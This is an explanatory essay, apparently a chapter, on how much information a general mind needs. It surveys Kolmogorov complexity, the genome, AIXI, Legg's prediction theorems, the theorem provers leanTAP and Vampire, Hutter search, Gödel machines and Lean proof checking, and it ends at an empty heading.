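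Doubling the running time then counts the same as adding one bit to the program.

No program can calculate K for every string. Gregory Chaitin showed that there is also a limit on what can be proved about K. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a version of his result in which no consistent formal system can prove K(x) ≥ c for any string x once c is large enough. Suppose a consistent system could do so for c = 1,000,000. We could then write a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one showing that K(x) ≥ 1,000,000 for some string x, and prints x. This program needs the system's axioms, some instructions for searching, and the number c, which takes about 20 bits. The whole program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that supposedly has no description shorter than a million bits.

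Building a working mind of a certain size would show that a mind needs no more information than that. But given a particular large program, nobody can prove that a much shorter description of it doesn't exist.

### A genome and a brain

The human genome provides the best-known upper limit. Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* begins with a simple count. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each can take one of four values, or 2 bits, which gives 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Each of us has two copies, but they are so similar that the second adds little information.

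The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, but these cover the design of the whole body. *Lost in translation* uses the full figure for the brain by assuming that every base matters to the brain, which it admits is implausible. People share almost 99% of their DNA with chimpanzees. The remaining 1.2% comes to about 9 megabytes, but a human mind requires more than that because the shared DNA contains the instructions for most of the brain.

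A list of the brain's connections would hold far more information than the genome can. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁴ connections between them. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, which is some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gets 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits for the same number of connections because it uses longer labels.

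Zador concluded that the genome must contain rules for growing connections instead of a list of every connection. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a brain of any size. *Lost in translation* goes further and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. But this follows only if no short set of rules could produce that architecture, which counting synapses does not show.

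In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short description can produce a network that already works. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights (connection strengths) to read handwritten digits. They also trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to generate each weight from labels for the two neurons it connects. With a genome 322 times smaller than the digit reader, the reader got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, it still got 79% right. On colour photographs, a network generated by a genome 92 times smaller got 76% right, compared with 89% for a fully trained one. The human genome would have to compress a full list of the brain's connections hundreds of times more than the genomes in these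 experiments did, but it doesn't have to encode connections that come from experience or chance.

Some people reject the genome as a limit because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one participant compared DNA to the seed from which a computer game generates a world, and suggested that the process of reading DNA is more complex than the DNA itself. Another replied that generating a world does not create useful design from nothing. If a useful arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, someone would have to search about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find one that produces it. The reply seems right to me, because the machinery that reads DNA is itself largely a product of DNA, and chemistry serves as the universal computer.

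The information in the genome is therefore a reasonable upper limit on how much of the mind's design can be inherited. What an adult knows can exceed that limit, since children also need years of language, company and experience.

### Short code and long weights

Some programs for general intelligence are far shorter than the genome, at least in theory. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. That theory gives every program that reproduces the data so far a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length, so shorter programs count more. AIXI uses these weights to predict the results of its actions and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits on one line, but no computer can evaluate it.

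A variant called AIXItl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. It is computable and would take about a page of code, including a simple search for proofs. But even a 1,000-bit length limit leaves more than 10³⁰¹ programs to consider. MC-AIXI, a version that people have run, considers a much narrower class of patterns and samples possible futures at random. It compiles to about 3 megabytes, most of it standard mathematics code, and has learned only toy problems such as very simple games. Legg's thesis calls the practical methods derived from such theories "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". AIXItl is thus good evidence that a short program can be generally intelligent if running time doesn't matter, but no evidence that one can do so at a usable speed.

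Language models have much longer descriptions, at least as developers store them. A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A minimal program to train it takes a few hundred lines, not counting standard libraries. That program, the training text and a record of any random choices determine the weights, so the shortest description of the weights cannot be much longer than all three combined. But the text runs to terabytes, and most of the model's knowledge comes from it.

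Training does not always need outside data. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the game's rules. This short instruction determines a large network. AlphaGeometry's network is similar, because the program generated its own training examples.

| Item | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 775 megabytes | upper limit on inherited design, including the body |
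| List of the brain's connections | 460 terabytes | wiring from inheritance, learning and chance, uncompressed |
| AIXItl | about a page of code | programmed design, if computing time is free |
| MC-AIXI | 3 megabytes | programmed design that runs but learns only toy problems |
| Bare training program for a language model | a few hundred lines | programmed design, without the training text |
| Trillion-parameter language model | 2 terabytes | learned information, uncompressed |

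A logic-based system's inference engine should be compared with the genome or the training program, and its knowledge base with the weights. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions took 50 bytes, its knowledge base would take up 1.5 gigabytes, about twice the size of the genome but less than a thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter model. Weights may be a wasteful way to store knowledge, so the gap in actual knowledge could be much smaller. Still, even if the inference engine were very short, its designer would probably have to supply a great deal of knowledge.

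### The sequence that does the opposite

All these figures are upper limits on what a mind needs. Legg proved a lower limit for programs that predict in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He defined a predictor as a program that reads any finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

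The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any predictor p. Build a sequence whose first bit is the opposite of what p guesses before it has seen anything. Make the second bit the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the first, and so on. Since p is wrong every time, it never learns this sequence.
2. A program can print the sequence by running the shortest version of p and flipping each guess. If the extra instructions take c bits, the sequence's description length is at most K(p) + c.
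3. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a description length of n or less. It cannot learn the sequence from step 1, so that sequence must have a description length greater than n.
4. Therefore K(p) + c > n, which means that K(p) > n − c.

For example, suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, which makes a tie again. These two steps repeat, so p guesses every bit wrong even though the sequence, 101010…, is simple enough for a child to continue.

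Legg writes Pₙ for the set of predictors that can learn every computable sequence with a description length of at most n. His theorem is

∀n ∈ ℕ: p ∈ Pₙ ⇒ K(p) >⁺ n,

where the small plus sign means that the inequality holds up to a constant that depends on neither n nor p. Guessing with probabilities does not avoid the problem, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that p thinks less likely.

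Legg also proved that a predictor in Pₙ need not be much longer than n bits. His example contains a large number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. The predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough bits, then follows one that agrees with the data so far. With enough data, it always settles on the right sequence. Almost all of the predictor's length encodes h, so the information it needs is about which programs run forever, not about any particular world.

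The theorem applies only to a predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to a certain description length. Legg proved that a machine can be simpler than a particular sequence it predicts. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros. People have nevertheless cited the theorem in online arguments to claim that a machine must be as complex as whatever it predicts.

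A longer description does not make a program more capable. Yudkowsky discusses a limit on programs that decide whether other programs will ever stop. A program that is right about all others up to some size must be about that size itself. Some people have inferred from this that an AI could improve itself only by taking in information from outside. He answers that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would also increase its description length. He adds that he would be astonished if a theoretical computer with 500 internal states could decide whether each computer with just 50 states will ever stop.

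### What nobody can prove about a predictor

Legg's second theorem limits what a formal system can prove about predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "p ∈ Pₙ", there is a number m such that, for every n > m and every predictor p in Pₙ, the system cannot prove the true statement "p ∈ Pₙ".

The argument resembles Chaitin's. Suppose a program searches through the system's proofs until it finds one that some p belongs to Pₙ, and then prints p. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, so K(p) is at most about log₂ n plus a constant. But by the first theorem, K(p) is at least about n. These bounds contradict each other for large n, so the search can never find such a proof. Legg estimated that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, less than two lines of text.

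Legg concluded that the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. Loosemore and Demski had reached similar conclusions about intelligence by other routes. The theorem rules out proofs of just one very demanding property, so it supports critics of the design claim less strongly than it appears to. Engineers can still prove that a predictor learns some narrower class of sequences, and Legg's paper contains such a proof.

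### Sequences too slow for our world

That proof concerns sequences printed by a program that, from some point on, always reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which is a generous limit. Legg showed that one short, fixed predictor learns every such sequence, however long the sequence's description. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. Among the programs whose output matches the data, it uses the first in a fixed order to predict the next bit. Any wrong program earlier in the order eventually makes a mistake or runs out of time, so the predictor settles on a correct one.

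So any sequence that only long predictors can learn must be extremely slow to compute. Again and again along the sequence, reaching the nth bit must take at least 2ⁿ steps, which would be about 10⁶⁰ steps for the 200th bit. Nothing suggests that the events a mind has to predict are like this. The sequence in the first proof is also unusual because it is built by running the predictor and contradicting each prediction. Natural events don't arise this way, although a good poker player comes close to doing this to an opponent. Legg's theorem therefore does not show that a mind for our world must have a long description.

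The short predictor is not a practical alternative. After just 100 bits of data, it would have to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for as many steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. Legg noted that his problem becomes trivial if one limits the time for producing sequences but not the predictors, and that limiting both makes the analysis much harder.

His first theorem does carry over to measures of complexity that count time. Flipping each of a fast predictor's guesses produces a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, and computing that sequence takes hardly longer than computing the guesses. But if the measure combines length and time, as Levin's does, the theorem implies only that a very general predictor must be long or slow. It does not determine how a designer should divide the complexity between length and time.

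People presumably have the same limits. If a newborn brain works like a computable predictor that can be described in at most 6.2 billion bits, there is a sequence with a description of about that length that it would never learn, even if it lived forever. An AGI has to match the range of human abilities, which does not require learning every sequence up to any particular description length.

### Use in arguments about opaque AI

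Researchers and commentators have recently used these results to argue that capable AI will always be hard to understand. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) expects that an intelligent system could start as a fairly short program but would become very complicated as it learned. He applies Legg's theorem to language models. The procedure for training a transformer is fairly simple, but people mostly care about how well the finished model learns from the text it is given, and the finished model is highly complicated. He doubts that an elegant starting program would make the result any safer.

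Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that the world is too complex for an AGI's source code to describe it readably. If the code had to contain facts such as "tires are usually black", he thought it would be enormous and inscrutable. Otherwise, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers those facts. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but the algorithm that produced GPT-3 was too, and that did not make GPT-3 itself readable.

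Byrnes's argument is stronger because it does not depend on sequences that take 10⁶⁰ steps to compute. A mind that knows many unrelated facts about the world has to store them. However, Cyc is a partial counterexample to the word "inscrutable", because its staff wrote such facts down and a trained person can read each formula. Wyeth describes a program that modifies itself until it looks like noise. Yudkowsky's argument implies that this program would still have a short description if it took in no outside data, but someone who saw only the result might never find that description.

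*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies description length to explanations, and argues that a perfect explanation of a model must be at least as complex as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a perfect explanation is a description of the model. The result sets no minimum in terabytes, since the model's shortest description may be far shorter than its weights.

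Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the system's performance and the complexity of its task. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probabilities of the AI's outputs as precisely as anyone likes. For a question X and its correct answer Y, they prove roughly that

prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ average description length of Y given X,

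with smaller terms left out. The error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. If the task is complex and the AI performs well, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people who write rules for AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

The inequality is correct but often weak, because an answer's description length cannot be much greater than the length of the answer itself. For an AI that writes one-page answers, the inequality's lower bound on the length of the explanation is therefore not much more than a page, unless X and Y stand for large batches of questions and answers.

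Suzuki and Wang hold that an explanation must be short to be understandable, because people can read and remember only so much. That is true for someone who wants to hold the whole explanation in mind, but a long explanation can still be simple in structure, like a telephone directory. A knowledge base with terabytes of formulas could be usable in the same way, as long as each formula made sense by itself and the formulas did not interact too much.

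## What theorem provers add to the estimate

The inference engine is the one part of a logic-based mind that people have already built many times, in programs of very different lengths. One complete prover for first-order logic, *leanTAP*, takes up only 360 bytes, or about four lines of text, according to its page at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Given enough time, it can prove every first-order theorem that the largest provers can, but in practice they solve many problems on which it fails. It is therefore unclear whether the 360 bytes or the much longer programs better indicate how large a mind's engine must be.

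### A prover in five clauses

leanTAP is written for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Beckert and Posegga (1994), in *leanTAP*, used the whole program as the opening of their abstract. With its variables renamed, it looks like this:

```
prove((A,B),Wait,Seen,Vars,Max) :- !,
    prove(A,[B|Wait],Seen,Vars,Max).
prove((A;B),Wait,Seen,Vars,Max) :- !,
    prove(A,Wait,Seen,Vars,Max),
    prove(B,Wait,Seen,Vars,Max).
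prove(all(X,F),Wait,Seen,Vars,Max) :- !,
    \+ length(Vars,Max),
    copy_term((X,F,Vars),(Y,G,Vars)),
    append(Wait,[all(X,F)],Wait2),
    prove(G,Wait2,Seen,[Y|Vars],Max).
prove(L,_,[M|Seen],_,_) :-
    (L = -N; -L = N) ->
    (unify(N,M); prove(L,[],Seen,_,_)).
prove(L,[Next|Wait],Seen,Vars,Max) :-
    prove(Next,Wait,[L|Seen],Vars,Max).
```

A comma between formulas means "and", a semicolon "or" and a minus sign "not". Like resolution, leanTAP argues backwards, starting from the premises joined to the denial of the query. Another small program first removes "there exists" and moves every "not" directly in front of a simple statement. Each of the five clauses then deals with one situation:

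1. If the current formula is "A and B", the program takes up A and puts B on a waiting list.
2. If it is "A or B", the program splits the problem into two cases and has to find a contradiction in both.
3. If it begins with "for all", the program makes a copy with a fresh variable, whose value it leaves open, and works on the copy. The original goes to the back of the waiting list, so that the program can use it again. If the case already contains the maximum number of variables, the program backs up and tries something else.
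4. If it is a simple statement or a denial of one, the program looks for its opposite among the statements it has already seen in this case. Unification may supply values for the variables. A match closes the case.
5. If there is no match, the program stores the statement and takes the next formula from the waiting list.

In the mug example, the program splits premise 2 into ¬Ceramic(x) and Brittle(x). Setting x = mug closes the ¬Ceramic case, because the mug is ceramic. The program then stores Brittle(mug) and splits premise 5 into four cases, all of which contradict a known fact or the denial of the query. The proof needs three variables, one for premise 2 and two for premise 5. The user doesn't have to guess this number, because Beckert and Posegga's *Logic Programming as a Basis for Lean Automated Deduction* gives a two-clause addition that tries one maximum after another. For each conclusion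 that follows from the premises, some maximum is large enough, so the program is complete.

The 360 bytes slightly understate the code required, since Prolog already handles matching terms and backing up after a wrong choice. But a Prolog system can be small too. In the 1980s, one ran on home computers with 48 kilobytes of memory.

### What the longer provers do with their code

Beckert and Posegga tried leanTAP on 30 problems from a standard collection by the philosopher Francis Jeffry Pelletier. It proved 29 of them, each in about a fifth of a second or less on a 1990s workstation. On one of the harder problems, a larger prover called 3TAP took more than ten times as long. They thought leanTAP was fast because its code was short and spent no time on overhead.

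The exception was Problem 34. It fits on one line, but it nests seven "if and only if"s, each of which splits into alternatives. With a maximum of four variables, leanTAP was still running after 30 minutes. Beckert and Posegga suspected that the right maximum, somewhere above 12, might give a proof very quickly. They also reported that a version a few lines longer solved the problem in about a tenth of a second, because it recognises when it can use a formula for several values of a variable without making a new copy each time. Both versions are complete, so the extra lines affected only how long the proof took to find.

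Jens Otten's leanCoP, another prover with a core of a few hundred bytes, gains speed by using different rules. It extends a proof only with a clause that contradicts something already on the current path, so it does less work on irrelevant premises. TPTP's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026), a catalogue of provers in that year's world championship, includes Connect++, which uses leanCoP's rules and essentially the same search.

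E and Vampire each have well over 100,000 lines of C or C++, making them roughly ten thousand times as long as leanTAP. Much of the code handles equality. leanTAP treats "equals" like any other relation, so the user has to add axioms for it, and these allow an enormous number of useless inferences. E and Vampire have special rules that replace a term with an equal one, usually only in the direction that makes formulas simpler. Other code builds indexes, so that the prover can find the clauses that match a new one without going through millions. Further routines delete clauses that other clauses make redundant, and choose among many search strategies, often running each for a short time. All this code affects how much time and memory the prover needs, but it doesn't make any more first-order theorems provable in principle.

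| Prover | Approximate size | Record |
|---|---|---|
| leanTAP | 360 bytes | 29 of 30 Pelletier problems in 1994 |
| leanCoP | a few hundred bytes for the core | a 2026 competitor still uses essentially its search |
| E | over 100,000 lines | a 2025 entrant, behind Vampire in every division |
| Vampire | over 100,000 lines | won all eight divisions in 2025 |

The 2025 results come from CASC-30, that year's world championship for automatic provers. Sutcliffe's *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition* (2026) reports that nineteen systems took part. TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025), a news page from a university that helps develop Vampire, adds that Vampire solved more problems than all the other systems combined. Vampire's clean sweep was the first in the competition's history. TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition* (2025) lists fourteen people behind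 the winning version. In 2026, when 23 systems entered, the organisers again ran an old version of the prover Prover9 as a fixed point for measuring progress, according to TPTP.

Pelletier's collection and the championship are different tests, so we can't use the table to work out how much ability each extra kilobyte adds. Beckert and Posegga recommended leanTAP for easy problems and for applications with little time to spare, but conceded that really hard problems need a sophisticated system. A logical core would also keep an advantage they pointed out: a person can verify a few lines of Prolog, but verifying thousands of lines of C is hard if not impossible.

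### A short program for a long proof

Some people have used short provers to argue that a mind could have a short description. A program that tries every possible proof in order of length will eventually find a proof of any provable statement. The prover and the statement therefore determine the proof, so the shortest description of even a very long proof cannot be much longer than the descriptions of the prover and the statement combined.

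The four-colour theorem, for example, states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check. A later team reduced the number of arrangements to 633, but nobody has found a proof that a person could check without a computer. Yet the statement, the axioms of set theory and a short prover would together take up a few kilobytes at most, and are enough to specify a complete proof.

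The same reasoning applies to a mind. If someone could define intelligent behaviour precisely, that definition and a search through all programs would be enough to specify a program that behaves that way. So the shortest description of a mind might be little longer than the definition of intelligent behaviour.

This is correct as a statement about description length. But if the shortest formal proof of the four-colour theorem is a million bits long, a blind search has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a number with some 301,000 digits. Levin's measure accounts for this by adding the logarithm of the running time to a program's length. A program that prints a stored proof of a million bits scores a little over a million bits. Blind search is no improvement by this measure, because the logarithm of the number of candidates is itself a million, which puts its score over a million too.

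*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on LessWrong, conjectured that every program for AGI has a high complexity by Levin's measure. It concluded that designing one from scratch might be intractable, that evolution had managed it by extraordinary luck, and that engineers would have to work from the human brain. A commenter objected that the measure counts only the logarithm of running time, so even a hopelessly long search of 2¹⁰⁰ steps adds just 100 bits, less than the length of a short sentence. The commenter added that a program meant to find an AGI could skip the search and output a program that runs the search first. The poster replied that a system with such a long start-up would not count as intelligent if the measure of intelligence takes computing resources into account.

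The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the limit on resources, and Levin's formula adds very little. Trained networks have since weakened the post's conclusion about the brain.

### The fastest program, after a delay

Blind search is easier to defend if it happens only once. In 1973, Levin described a general method for solving problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs at the same time, gives each program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time, and checks everything they print. If a program of l bits can solve the problem, Levin's method takes at most about 2ˡ times as long as that program.

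Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, dropped the condition that answers must be quick to check. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, his main idea was to search through proofs instead of programs. The user supplies a program that gives right answers but may be very slow, or just a formal definition of the right answer. Three routines then run side by side:

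- Routine A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for any that ends with a statement of the form "program p always gives the same answer as the user's program, and takes at most t(x) steps on input x". It puts each such p and t on a list.
- Routine B also gets 10%. It calculates t(x) for the programs on the list and keeps track of which has the lowest limit for the current input.
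- Routine C gets the other 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever B finds a better one. When a program finishes, C prints the answer and stops everything.

Hutter proved that for every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. On large enough inputs, the algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, as long as the time limits are easy to calculate. Nobody has to know that program in advance. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps by the school method, and Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n²·⁸¹. If a provably correct method with n² log n steps exists, Hutter's algorithm already matches it apart from the constants.

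The problem is the size of the constants c and d. For a proof of k bits, c is about 40 · 2ᵏ⁺¹ · k², leaving out a further factor, so a proof of only 1,000 bits gives roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps. The school method would need that many steps only for tables with about 10¹⁰³ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If the program and its time limit together take up 500 bits, d is about 10¹⁵². Hutter called his bounds for the constants "tremendous". He noted that a user with many inputs has to run the c steps only once, and hoped that better theorem provers could make the constants smaller.

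He also concluded that one program can be both among the shortest and, on large enough inputs, nearly the fastest. If the user gives the algorithm the shortest program that provably gives the right answers, however slow it is, the result is only a fixed number of bits longer and has the same guarantee of speed. A longer program can save only a finite number of steps. This doesn't settle how long a mind has to be, because that number may be 10³⁰⁹, and no mind will ever reach inputs large enough for it to stop mattering.

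### Programs that vote on the next action

Hutter's algorithm answers questions but does not act. AIXItl, his computable agent, uses a proof search to decide which programs may choose its actions. The designer limits programs to l bits in length and t steps per decision, and also sets a maximum length for proofs. AIXItl first examines every proof up to that length. It keeps each program within the limits for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates the reward it will earn. All the programs it keeps then run for every decision. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and AIXItl carries out the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a bad program could be selected every time by overstating its reward.

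Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, described AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. The exact theorem, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, covers only agents whose reward estimates have a proof within the length limit, and it compares agents by those estimates. An excellent program may therefore lose the vote because only a low reward estimate can be proved for it. This would probably happen to a neural network whose behaviour nobody can analyse.

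Checking the proofs takes time proportional to k² · 2ᵏ, where k is the maximum length of a proof in bits. Each decision afterwards takes about t · 2ˡ steps. If useful programs need a megabyte, 2ˡ has about 2.4 million digits.

In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one participant argued that, contrary to the usual view, the best general agent would take a few hundred lines of C, while human abilities such as vision and language are hard to program because they are narrow. Another called AIXItl "basically brute-force search" and its optimality trivial, because brute force is unbeatable only for an agent that knows nothing about its problems. An agent in the real world can assume, for example, that resources are limited and that efficiency matters. This criticism is unfair to the theorem, which also covers agents with built-in knowledge if they meet its conditions, but it explains well why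 an agent with built-in knowledge would do better than AIXItl on any real computer.

### A prover that may rewrite itself

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objected that the provers in both of Hutter's designs can never improve themselves and would always be slower than necessary by constant factors, typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He proposed a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, including its prover. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what is known about its surroundings, and its goal, such as earning as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

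While the ordinary program runs, the prover searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected value than carrying on as before. When it finds both, the machine switches. For example, suppose the fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The machine may have time to prove that leaving now is better than continuing to think, even though it doesn't have time to work out the best route.

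Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, each switch is the best available relative to the goal and the original prover. Not switching leaves the prover free to find better programs later, so a proof that switching is better must also show that it beats continuing the search. The machine has to pass up any improvement that it cannot prove to be one, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that in some environments it could never prove that any change was useful.

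Self-improvement doesn't speed up the search for the first useful proof, because the machine has to find it with the prover it was given. Schmidhuber's initial prover tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives more time to the shorter ones. If such a program consists of 20 instructions and there are 64 to choose from at each place, it gets 1/64²⁰ of the time, so finding the proof can take about 10³⁶ times as long as running that one program. A designer who knows which kinds of proof are likely to be useful can make this number much smaller by building that knowledge in, but this makes the machine's initial description longer.

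### What extra length buys

All three designs are short and general, but they would be useless on any computer that anyone could build. A complete and general design can be described briefly if its running time doesn't matter. To see how a time limit changes this, let L(T) be the length of the shortest program that reaches some standard, such as the range of an educated adult, using at most T steps for each task. L can only fall as T grows, because a program that meets a tight time limit also meets a looser one. L is small when T is astronomically large, as AIXItl illustrates, but people who want to build a mind need to know L for a T that a real computer can manage, and that value is still unknown.

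A little extra information can save a lot of time. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. A program that applies this definition directly recomputes the same numbers repeatedly, making about 7 × 10²⁰ calls to reach the hundredth. If it stores the last two numbers instead, it needs only 98 additions and is hardly any longer.

Demski, in *Thoughts on Guiding Inference* (2009), thought that mathematicians name new objects and look for patterns in sequences largely to make later reasoning faster. He sketched a reasoning system that would do the same. It would collect methods of calculation, record when each one applies and how long it can take, and use the quickest, searching for a proof only as a last resort. This resembles Hutter's algorithm, but with a growing stock of methods in place of most of the blind search. Demski wanted the system to use its methods to find better ones,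 and pointed out that it would need fairly good ones to begin with, though nobody knows how many.

Demski also estimated the risk from AI on his blog that April, again without a figure for the length of the algorithm. He relied on hardware trends, which suggested that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power between 2020 and 2030. Computers already seemed to have about as much processing power as a mouse, but no program was as capable as a mouse, so he concluded that the missing ingredient was an algorithm. He guessed that someone would find it within 5 to 20 years. He put the chance of a very bad outcome at 0.1%, 1% or 10%, depending on whether this took up to 10, 15 or 20 years, for an average of 3.7%. He called the estimate extremely rough, and it did not draw on theorem provers.

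In another post that month, Demski described a simple predictor that improves when given more time for each prediction, and offered it as a counterexample to Legg's argument that powerful predictors must be complex. Legg replied that his theorem still applies for any fixed time limit, and Demski accepted the correction. The predictor still illustrates how a designer can use more computing time instead of a longer program, but only up to a point.

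Theorem provers let us measure this trade-off, though for a much narrower standard than human ability. leanTAP, at 360 bytes of Prolog, solves 29 problems in a fraction of a second each, and a version a few lines longer solves the thirtieth. The length of Vampire's code is also only an upper limit on what its results require, since a shorter program might do as well. Still, the growth from leanTAP to Vampire suggests that solving hard problems quickly takes a good deal of extra information. But a few megabytes is far less than the human genome, so a mind could include an engine of that size and still be fairly compact.

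Competition results cannot show whether such an engine would be enough, because every problem in the championship comes with its premises and an exact statement of what to prove. Hutter admitted that his algorithm "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems, and most of what people do is poorly specified. Someone who asks a machine to tidy the kitchen has not defined "tidy", and a prover of any length can start only after something else has supplied a definition and the relevant facts about the kitchen.

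## What language models and proof checkers show

Current language models give usable advice on tidying a kitchen, although nobody supplied them with a definition of "tidy" or a list of facts about kitchens. They learned both from text. They also write software, explain jokes and prove theorems. Their developers trained them as neural networks and did not build them around an inference engine or a knowledge base. This is strong evidence that a machine can become very general without a hand-built logical core.

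Language models are not yet AGI, and the abilities they still lack may need logic, but this was more plausible when they couldn't yet prove difficult theorems. Training may also have produced something like a logical core inside the networks, and researchers can explain too little of what happens in a large network to rule this out. If training did produce one, people don't have to design it themselves.

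The success of networks doesn't prove that a logical core could never be enough, and the effort has been very unequal. Cyc has cost far less over four decades than a leading developer of language models spends in a year. In a trivial sense, logic can do anything a network does. An engineer could write each of the network's weights as a formula, add axioms for arithmetic, and let a prover deduce the next word. With a trillion weights, this would take about two trillion multiplications and additions per word, each much slower than on an ordinary chip. The result would satisfy the knowledge claim and the inference claim, but it would be no easier to understand than the original network. It is still unknown whether formulas that people can read one by one could support a general mind at a usable speed. One project's failure doesn't prove that they can't, though Cyc's record is discouraging.

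### The bitter lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results), published the essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to capture how strong players think, but the machine that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton gave similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but later holds progress back.

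Cyc and the language models that came after the essay both fit this history well. But Sutton named learning and search as the two methods that make good use of more computing power, and theorem provers and SAT solvers are search programs. His lesson therefore counts against writing down what people know, and much less against inference. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people still supply a good deal of what makes networks work. For example, the designers of image networks had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's pattern is real, but it generalises from a few fields and doesn't explain why using written knowledge would always have to work less well.

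### How Lean checks a proof

In the work that has brought networks and logic together most successfully, a language model writes proofs and a proof checker tests them. The usual checker is Lean, which is also a language for writing mathematics. Its logic is more expressive than first-order logic. Part of the mug example looks like this in Lean:

```
example (Thing : Type) (mug : Thing)
    (Ceramic Brittle : Thing → Prop)
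    (h1 : Ceramic mug)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Ceramic x → Brittle x) :
    Brittle mug := h2 mug h1
```

Everything before the sign `:=` states the theorem, and `h2 mug h1` is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "if A then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Here `h2` takes an object and a proof that the object is ceramic, and returns a proof that it is brittle. Applied to `mug` and `h1`, it returns a proof that the mug is brittle, which is the type the theorem requires. Lean would reject `h2 floor h1`, where `floor` is some other object, because `h1` is a proof about the mug.

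A part of Lean called the kernel, which is only several thousand lines long, makes this final check. People rarely write out the full proof. They write commands called tactics, such as "use induction" or "simplify", which other programs expand into a complete proof for the kernel. As in AlphaGeometry, a bad suggestion should only waste time, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or a language model chose the tactics.

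The kernel checks only the theorem someone wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The proof establishes a counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), but the Lean proof covers only one.

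Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean display a false, few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Important proofs are therefore worth running through a second, independently written checker, which is unlikely to have the same fault.

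### How AlphaProof learned

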